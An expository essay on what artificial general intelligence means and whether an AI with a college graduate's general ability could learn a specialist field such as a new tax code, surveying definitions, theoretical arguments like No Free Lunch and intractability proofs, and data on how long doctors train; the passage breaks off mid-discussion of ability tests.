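# Can an AI with an educated adult's general ability teach itself a specialist field? What AGI means and what would show that it exists

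## What AGI and the college-graduate baseline mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability that people have, unlike a system that does one thing, such as play chess. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and others by a system's inner workings, its economic impact or "vibes". Another definition is based on an educated adult, such as a smart college graduate who has no profession yet but could enter one.

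A typical college graduate cannot draft a will or read a brain scan, but could learn to with study and practice. Whether a machine could have that ability to learn is a separate question from whether one can already do a lawyer's or radiologist's work. Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from treating evidence on one question as if it settled the other.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud considered what would happen to the balance of power if states could automate the making and running of their arsenals. He used the term for machines at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and replace a human mind in almost any industrial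 or military operation. They did not have to be conscious. He added that people could copy such a machine "without a 20-year educational process". Every new doctor has to go through medical school, but a machine that had learned medicine could be copied with that knowledge.

Computer scientists got the name AGI from another source. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recounts that Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, published in 2007. The book defines AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in many contexts, and are able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. The idea that such a system should learn things its makers had not put in is therefore nearly as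 old as the name, though only some later definitions kept it.

Researchers adopted the term AGI partly because they were dissatisfied with their own field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to around 2000, when some people thought that projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, were no longer aimed at building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone whose work was "narrow", though much of that work contributed to later progress. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She says that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast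 but plan badly. Her objection counts against treating general intelligence as a single quantity, but it doesn't rule out the graduate question, because we can ask whether a system can learn tax law without assuming that a single faculty does the learning.

Mitchell also describes how the meaning of AGI narrowed. As robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, people dropped physical tasks from their definitions, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Most current definitions cover only such cognitive work, so tax advice is a better test case than surgery.

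### Doing a task and learning it

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun of New York University, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A *performance definition* is based on what a system can already do, and a *learning definition* is based on what it can learn to do and how efficiently.

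OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills, so a machine built with every skill already installed would qualify.

The employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, has much the same scope. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes its history. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test based on the jobs that people hold. He first required programs to perform those jobs, and later only to have the potential to automate the economically important ones. MIRI suggested running the test with a list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, but noted that probably no single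 human could pass the exams for any long list. It added that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and that a true AGI would train itself in the required skills much faster. Because the candidate can train before the exams, they measure how well it learned.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", grades systems by depth of performance and breadth of tasks. Above "Emerging", the lowest AI level, the grades are percentiles of adults who already have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile. The top two levels, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), require reaching the 99th percentile and then outperforming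 every human. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks.

So far this definition is based on performance, and it is demanding because nobody matches the median practising accountant, translator, programmer and radiologist. Yet Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. A system that matched the median specialist on most tasks but could learn nothing new would meet the performance standard but lack the prerequisite, and the scale has no rule for that case. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks to use, as Scientific American points out.

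Goertzel's robot college student test is a test of the ability to learn. As MIRI quotes it, the test is met when a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. It covers a university curriculum, and the requirement about classes matters most, because a system that had absorbed the textbooks and past exams before term began could earn the degree while showing very little about its ability to learn.

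Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, puts the most weight on learning. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge. People rely instead on *continual learning*, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill as they go without losing what they knew before. He described the goal as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel suggested that he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows every job. They were discussing superintelligence, so they had in mind a learner far quicker than a graduate, but the same kind of definition also works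 for a slower one.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that defining AGI by learning has a practical advantage over defining it by performance. Testing a performance definition requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas a learning definition comes with its own measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This is true, but someone still has to choose the tasks, make sure they are new to the system, and decide what level of skill is good enough.

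Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance family. It did not hold under DeepMind's levels or under definitions based on human cognitive testing or on efficiency in acquiring skills (François Chollet's is the best known of these last), and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are neither independent nor current. It is still hard to dispute that the definitions measure different quantities and that more evidence about one does not settle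 the others.

### Which human is the yardstick

The term "human-level" does not specify which human. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, from the LessWrong forum, objects to requiring that AGI be able to do whatever any human can do, because such a system would need a genius's ability in every field, which no human has. One commenter replied that everything interesting humanity does is the work of people with abilities that most humans lack, so a label for average ability misses what made AGI a concern. Another suggested, as a compromise, the level of a median human who has had one month of training for the task. The essay's author accepted something close to this and allowed the machine the same training, since no system could know an organisation's classified procedures "from the factory".

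Formal proposals differ in whom they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They argue that real-world tasks draw on abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. Such a sample would include some graduates and specialists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for a battery of cognitive tests.

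| Yardstick | What the person can do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with secondary education | Ordinary adult tasks that draw on school knowledge | The comparison sample of Burnell and colleagues |
| Well-educated adult | A wide range of cognitive tasks, with proficiency | *A Definition of AGI* |
| College graduate | Master a course of study; not yet practise a profession | Goertzel's robot student, as quoted by MIRI |
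| Working specialist | Do the paid work of one field | Nilsson's employment test; the "Competent" and "Expert" levels of Morris and colleagues |
| The best in each field | Outperform 99% or more of skilled adults | The top two levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* |

"Smart college graduate" is an informal label that none of the definitions above uses, though Goertzel's student is the closest match. Here, the *graduate baseline* means the general ability of a smart college graduate who has no specialist training or work experience. *Specialist competence* means the ability to do a trained professional's work in one field to the standard that the field accepts.

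The label is useful because it combines two abilities that Goldfeder and colleagues separate when they ask why people call human intelligence general. An educated person can do a wide range of everyday tasks and can also specialise in a field such as medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess. The graduate already has the breadth but has yet to choose a specialism. The label is a loose standard of measurement, though, because it doesn't specify how smart the graduate is, and a chemistry graduate has started on a specialism while a philosophy graduate may not have. Anyone who uses the baseline in a test has to name the comparison group and state how much training it received.

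### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. In the main phase of training, called pre-training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Sutskever describes the material as the whole world as people have projected it onto text, and says developers hardly need to select it because they want all of it. It includes tax statutes, textbooks and taxpayers' complaints.

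*Reinforcement learning* usually comes next. The model attempts a problem, perhaps in thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. The algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage developers have to choose the practice tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they often base them on the kinds of test they want their models to do well on. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he thinks today's models are more like the first.

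The comparison is an intuition and proves nothing by itself, but it shows why a high score is hard to interpret. The two students differ a hundredfold in *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level, and a contest result doesn't show that difference. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, makes scores even harder to interpret. Mitchell told Scientific American that bar exams and similar tests cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do much else that lawyers do, but we can't safely assume the same of a machine.

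Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. After that, the model can draw on what the weights hold and on its *context*, the limited amount of text and other input it can take into account at one time. A model can improve at a task by using what is in its context, such as three worked examples that a user has pasted in. This is called *in-context learning*. It does not change the weights, so the model loses the improvement once the examples leave the context.

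Software outside the model can bring back what the model found out earlier. This software, called the *harness*, feeds the model input, stores its notes and carries out its actions, such as running a calculation or opening a file. With a suitable harness, a model can write down what it found out on Monday and read the note on Tuesday. Whether this amounts to continual learning depends on how much of a skill fits into notes, and only experiments can show that.

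It also matters whether one judges the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and people will use them together anyway. They admit the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. For professional work the whole system seems the better choice, since clients expect a tax adviser to consult files. The result then holds for that model in that harness, and may differ in another.

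### A tax code enacted after training

Suppose that a country abolishes its tax law and enacts a new national code, with new categories of income, new reliefs and new rules on evidence. A language model finished its training some months earlier. The model cannot have memorised the code, because the code did not exist. (If parliament had debated drafts in public, the training data might contain much of the wording, so assume that it had not.)

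A smart graduate who has never filled in a tax return could learn to practise under this code. She would read it, work through examples, make mistakes under a supervisor, and find out which provisions interact and which the tax office enforces. After enough of this, clients could rely on her.

The model starts with some advantages over her because its training covered the old law and the tax laws of other countries, and new codes borrow heavily from old ones. It could therefore answer many questions correctly without having learned the new code, so a fair test would concentrate on where that code differs from earlier ones. Someone can give the model the new code either by putting the text into its context, alongside notes that the harness keeps, or by training it further, which changes its weights. Looking up a relief in the text is the easy part of practice. Practice also requires noticing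 when a relief the client has not mentioned is relevant, and not repeating in June an error that a supervisor corrected in March.

Now imagine that developers train a system on the work of every profession, including millions of graded tax returns under the old law. The day before the reform, it outperforms human specialists at most paid work, so it is AGI by OpenAI's charter. After the reform, with the new code in its context, it quotes the right sections but keeps reverting to the old categories, and its fortieth return contains the same errors as its first. Its developers have to train a successor to have a system that is useful for tax again. The original system is still AGI under the charter, because tax is a small part of all valuable work. Under a definition based on learning, it is not AGI, provided that it does equally badly with other new material.

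A system could also fail the charter's test but meet a definition based on learning. Suppose it finishes training with a good general education and no professional skill. On its first day it cannot complete a tax return under any code, and it does not outperform humans at most valuable work. Six months later, after roughly as much study and supervision as the graduate had, it practises competently under the new code and retains what it has learned. It would have done as well if it had been assigned insurance or building regulations instead.

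The failure in this second case might be temporary. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of one learner could take different jobs across the economy and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. If that pooling worked, a system that began with no profession would eventually meet the charter's definition too, and Gubrud's remark about copying without 20 years of schooling would apply to every profession that any copy had mastered. The drilled system could not come to meet the learning definition in a similar way, because more training on existing professions would add to what it can do without making it a better learner, unless the ability to learn turns out to grow with the amount of training.

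## Theoretical arguments about whether a general learner is possible

Graduates learn tax law, insurance and building regulations, so at least one kind of physical system can start with a general education and become a specialist. People who expect machines to do the same often argue from this fact. Some of their opponents answer with theorems about the limits of learning.

### The existence argument

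The argument from the human example has four premises:

1. Graduates learn specialisms that they did not know before.
2. The brain does this learning, with the help of a body, books and teachers, and the brain is a physical system.
3. People can build another physical system with the features of the brain that matter for learning.
4. A digital computer can have those features, because computation can reproduce them.

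The claims about graduates and their brains are enough to establish that some physical system can learn a specialism. Showing that a machine could do so also requires the claims about building and computing. Someone who thinks the mind is not physical will reject the claim about brains. But if the brain is physical, it is hard to deny that people could in principle build something that learns as well as a brain does, since no known law of physics limits learning to living tissue.

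The claim about computation has more serious opponents, including the physicist Roger Penrose. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes his proposal that human cognition may well be computation in some sense, but of a kind that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. If he is right, engineers would need a different kind of hardware, and the existence argument would support only a machine of that kind.

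Even if all four premises are granted, the argument doesn't establish how to build a general learner, how long that would take or what resources it would need, so a person could accept every premise and still expect no such machine this century. The argument does put an upper limit on the time and energy needed for one step, learning a profession, because a graduate can do it with a few years of study and an ordinary diet. But her brain is the product of billions of years of evolution and two decades of upbringing, and the argument doesn't show how much of this engineers can skip. It also doesn't settle whether pre-training and reinforcement learning can produce such a learner.

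### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He thought this would be quicker than directly writing a program able to pass for human in conversation, which he estimated would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have needed some fifty years to write it, provided that they threw nothing away.

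Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a program to simulate it would be fairly easy to write. Experimenters would try out one such program, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, but expected the experimenters' judgement to make it faster.

Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, but he noticed that their number limits how much information a pupil can get from them. Forty tax returns marked only "pass" or "fail" give a pupil at most 40 bits of information, less than a typical sentence of a tax code. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well. Developers of language models now use both methods, with text in pre-training and scores in reinforcement learning, although a model receives most of its text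 in one enormous batch instead of through the lessons Turing planned for his machine.

Turing had taught a small child machine a few things, but he said his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He was proposing a research plan and did not yet have evidence that it would work.

### Universal intelligence and the ideal agent AIXI

Turing had no scale on which to compare one learner with another. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

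Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
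- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

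The weighting makes the scale nearly useless for measuring whether a system can learn a profession. A national tax code would take up many thousands of bits even after the best possible compression, so an environment that contained one would have a weight of less than 2^(−1,000). If a system could not learn tax law, its score would barely drop. A high score therefore would not establish that an agent is good at learning tax law, although an agent that did well in a huge variety of environments with short descriptions might be.

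Hutter also described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case which programs will stop. K(μ) cannot be computed for the same reason, because to be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out shorter ones that are still running. Hutter devised a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each after a fixed time. However, the work doubles with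 every extra bit of permitted length, and a limit of 100 bits allows more than 10^30 programs.

AIXI shows that a perfectly general learner can be defined without contradiction, but it is a poor guide to building one because it assumes unlimited computation. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, takes it as an axiom that every intelligent system has limited memory and processing speed. Without this axiom, he argues, researchers overlook problems that every real learner has, such as what to forget. He defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt to an open environment with limited resources. In an open environment, regularities that the learner has relied on may stop holding, for example when a new tax code takes effect.

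Xu adds that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but not when they are tested afterwards. On that view, a language model with frozen weights is no longer intelligent. But Xu's definition of adaptation requires only that performance tends to improve and that the system's internal state changes in some direction. In-context learning arguably meets both conditions, though only temporarily.

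### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out general learners. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning from examples does better than any other on cases it has not seen. In 1997 he and William Macready published a version for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem.

A small example contains the whole idea. Suppose that a taxpayer's right to a relief depends on two yes-or-no facts: whether she has a dependent child and whether her income is low. Computer scientists would describe the rule as a Boolean function of two bits. There are four kinds of taxpayer and the rule can grant or refuse the relief to each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. A learner finds out what happens to three of the four kinds and has to predict the fourth. These two rules agree on the first three rows:

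| Dependent child | Low income | Rule A: relief for either or both | Rule B: relief for exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refused | Refused |
| Yes | No | Granted | Granted |
| No | Yes | Granted | Granted |
| Yes | Yes | Granted | Refused |

Only two rules fit those three rows. Whatever the learner predicts for the taxpayer with a child and a low income, it will be right under only one of them. The three observed results can form eight patterns, and each pattern leaves two rules that disagree in this way. Every learner, even a clever graduate, is therefore right under exactly eight of the 16 rules, an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

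The average is 50% only because it counts all 16 rules equally. Suppose that, in this country, meeting an additional condition never disqualifies anyone from a relief. Only six rules are then possible: relief for nobody, for everybody, for parents, for people on low incomes, for people in either group, and for only those in both groups. A learner that always predicts "granted" for the low-income parent is right under five of these six rules, or 83%. It is right under only three of the ten rules that this country never uses, so its average over all 16 is still 50%.

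Researchers call a learner's built-in leaning towards some answers an *inductive bias*. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, which are thought to learn easily from photographs because their bias fits the structure of natural images. Whether a bias helps depends on what the world is like, so a proof that learning must fail would need facts about our universe, which the No Free Lunch theorems don't contain.

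Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They argue that a system with finite energy would have to spread it over infinitely many tasks, leaving next to nothing for each. This objection is fair against a universal scope but much weaker against the graduate baseline, because professions are few compared with computable tasks and have a great deal in common. They all use language, most use arithmetic and records, and all involve people with ordinary motives. Someone who has learned accounting already knows part of what she needs for tax, so her effort isn't divided between them in the way the energy argument assumes.

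Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones, and Xu agrees that a specialised system will most probably do better on any problem fixed in advance. They may well be right, but some problems are not fixed in advance, such as learning a tax code that parliament has yet to write.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans can't be good at everything, because no learner can be. They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks their survival depended on, and that we think we are general because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Programs that play far better than he does are not particularly hard to write, so they think he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

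Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both rejected this. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argue that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or attention. Even if the brain were approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, it could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

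Much of this is a disagreement about a word, as a larger version of the relief example shows. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 kinds of taxpayer and 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Most of these rules follow no pattern, and hardly anyone could memorise even one of them, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right about a clerk working from memory. Hassabis and Musk are right if the same clerk has the 1,024 cases printed on a few dozen sheets of paper, because the clerk could then apply any of the rules without a mistake.

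Whether human learning ability deserves to be called general matters little for the graduate baseline, because people have already mastered every existing profession. Carlsen's weakness against computers is also irrelevant, as long as the standard in a field is what trained people do.

Part of the dispute is about feasibility. If evolution gave people inductive biases that happen to suit human work, those biases may be why a graduate can learn a profession in only a few years. A machine without them would need far more examples, or would have to get equivalent biases from elsewhere. Pre-training on human-written text might supply some, but only experiments can measure how much.

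### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious theoretical case against AGI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation, which Penrose denies, and that human-like AI is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that no one can feasibly make it by learning from data.

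Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a human-like AI is intractable. More exactly, they call it *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP, some of which have no known tractable method.

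They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in ideal circumstances. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of what humans do in them, and she can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the number of bits needed to describe it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour. On the right, |B_s| / |B| is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If five of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, chance is 0.5%, and for n = 100 a program that scored 0.51% could be good enough.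 Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible, rather than every time.

The proof works by contradiction and relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.

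Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle could give it the bit strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, no perfect program would exist. This would solve the puzzle tractably, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

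Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also rule out building the mind piece by piece, because they argue that a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

In a published reply, Guerzhoy accepts the mathematics of the puzzle but disputes that it applies to people. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any source that a fast program can imitate. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn from *every* such source, which computer scientists had long known, and leaves open whether a method can learn from human behaviour. Much as in the No Free Lunch theorems, the difficulty comes from including worlds without helpful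 structure.

Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks machines can already do. The steps of the proof stay the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, although neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. They would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. He concludes that the result is not even a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's work easier by giving her perfect data, but may have made it harder by allowing her data to come from anywhere.

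This objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands, though not against every possible successor.

A repaired version of the argument would have to show that human behaviour lacks learnable structure. One route starts from the assumption that people can in principle compute anything computable, which van Rooij and colleagues mention and Hassabis and Musk share. If people carry out arbitrary procedures, records of what they do should contain patterns that no learner could find. Guerzhoy answers that this is far from obvious, because people have little working memory and use pen and paper for long procedures, and a learner that also sees the written steps may find the patterns much more easily.

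The proof also seems at odds with what language models do. Dr Ingenia's program needs to do only slightly better than chance, and models predict human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent likeness to humans disappears under rigorous tests. They could add that text is only one part of behaviour, and that their theorem concerns how the computing resources needed grow as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, and he accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases.

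In his later paper, Guerzhoy uses the existence argument against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event occurred or P = NP, which would make the problems in NP tractable. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but he finds it easier to doubt this than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred. However, intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and his dilemma leaves out the possibility that evolution solved an intractable problem at a single size, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it. Evolution also did not have to learn from a record of human behaviour, whereas Dr Ingenia does.

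### Objections to neural networks in particular

Some sceptics accept that a machine could learn as people do but deny that neural networks, which include language models, ever will. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that no increase in scale will turn neural networks into AGI. Bui describes them as static devices for approximating functions, a "sophisticated sponge", and argues that they cannot reorganise their own structure, which Bui considers necessary for intelligence. The argument is conceptual and draws on philosophy, neuroscience and learning theory.

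Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. Bui replies that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, even though they exist. For this reason, Guerzhoy concludes that surprisingly many sceptical arguments come down to whether networks can learn a skill from a feasible amount of data, even when they appear to be about something deeper. He includes among these LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world, because a large network could probably represent such a model if training on text could produce it.

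Bui's objection that networks are static can be tested in the same way. If a model could not learn a profession either from notes in its context or from further training, that would support Bui's diagnosis. If it could learn one by either method, its inability to reorganise itself would not matter for this purpose.

### What theory implies for the graduate baseline

The theorems about learning from examples don't cover learning by reading the rule, which a graduate does all the time. In the relief example, three observed cases could not settle the fourth, but one sentence in the statute does: "the relief is due to anyone who meets either condition or both". Turing wanted his child machine to be able to learn this way too. A reader still needs to know the language and have some sense of how statutes work, and she will find gaps that only practice can fill. But a system that already has this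 general knowledge faces a much smaller problem than Dr Ingenia, who has to recover all of human behaviour from samples. It also doesn't have to behave like a human tax adviser, as long as its work meets the standard of the field.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of AGI is undefined until the claimant specifies the distribution of tasks, the method of evaluation and the resources allowed. A small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies. The paper also claims to prove that no computable procedure can approve every system that qualifies as AGI and no others. The claimed result also applies when a system assesses itself.

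The result resembles Henry Rice's long-established theorem that no program can decide, for all other programs, whether their behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It rules out a perfect examiner for every conceivable system, but a single system can still be given an ordinary examination, just as licensing boards examine accountants even though some who pass later prove incompetent.

A usable claim about the graduate baseline would therefore list the professions the examiners will draw from and state how much study time, supervision and computing the candidate may use. None of the theorems gives a figure for how much of each a machine would need. For people, there are records of how many years and cases training takes.

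## How people get from a degree to specialist competence

A graduate who wants to become a family doctor in the United States needs at least seven more years of training, four in medical school and three in residency, where she treats patients under supervision. Medical training is one of the longest of any profession, so it gives a high estimate of how much training a graduate needs to reach specialist competence.

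### Hours and patients in a doctor's training

Primary Care Coalition's *Compare the Education Gaps Between Primary Care Physicians and Nurse Practitioners* divides those seven years as follows:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Lectures | 2,700 |
| Private study | 3,000 |
| Clinical years of medical school | 6,000 |
| Residency | 9,000–10,000 |
| Total | 20,700–21,700 |

Nearly three-quarters of the total is clinical work. The Coalition, a partnership of three Texas doctors' associations, wrote the leaflet to argue that nurse practitioners have too little training to replace doctors, so it had a motive to count generously. It simply assumed 750 hours of private study a year. The American Medical Association's *Physicians are trained to lead*, which makes the same case, gives 12,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training for physicians in general.

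The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets the rules for US residencies, fixed the length of the family medicine residency at 36 months (ACGME, 2017). The Coalition's figure for residency therefore works out at about 60 hours a week, which is plausible given the 80-hour limit that Lark, Airhart and colleagues describe in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*. The *Residency Accreditation Toolkit* from the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine (STFM) counts a full month as 200 hours or 250 patient encounters. At that rate, three years would come to 7,200 hours and 9,000 encounters. The encounter count is only a rough guide to how many cases a new family doctor has seen, but it is more useful than hours for a comparison with a machine.

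The required length is partly convention. Family doctors usually do two years of residency in Canada and three in the US. *Patient Volume Requirements* (2025) describes an ACGME proposal that every US residency in emergency medicine should last four years and have at least 3,000 patients per resident. The ACGME board rejected the change to four years because it wanted more data, according to *Program Requirements Approved by the ACGME Board of Directors*, a notice from CORD, the association of emergency residency directors. Residents also do much of a hospital's routine work and presumably learn little from some of it. The official hours therefore show how much training is enough for most people who complete it, but the minimum could be much lower.

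Supervision loosens as residents improve. Under *direct* supervision, as ACGME (2017) defines it, the supervising doctor is physically present with the resident and the patient. Under *indirect* supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available. Under *oversight*, the loosest arrangement, the supervisor reviews cases and gives feedback after the resident has delivered the care. Senior doctors decide when each resident gets more independence, so two residents who have worked the same number of hours may have had very different amounts of help.

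### Ability as a predictor of performance

People differ in how well they do a job after training, and general intelligence seems an obvious reason. To find out how much it matters, psychologists give workers a test of general cognitive ability and compare the scores with their supervisors' ratings. The correlation between the two, called the test's *validity*, is 0 if the scores have no relation to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The best-known estimate is 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

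Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that psychologists had considerably overestimated such correlations. The dispute is about how to correct the raw data. In the studies behind the older estimate, the average correlation was only 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which makes the measured correlation lower than the true one. To correct for this, Hunter divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60, where 0.60 is a measure of how well supervisors agree, and got 0.36.

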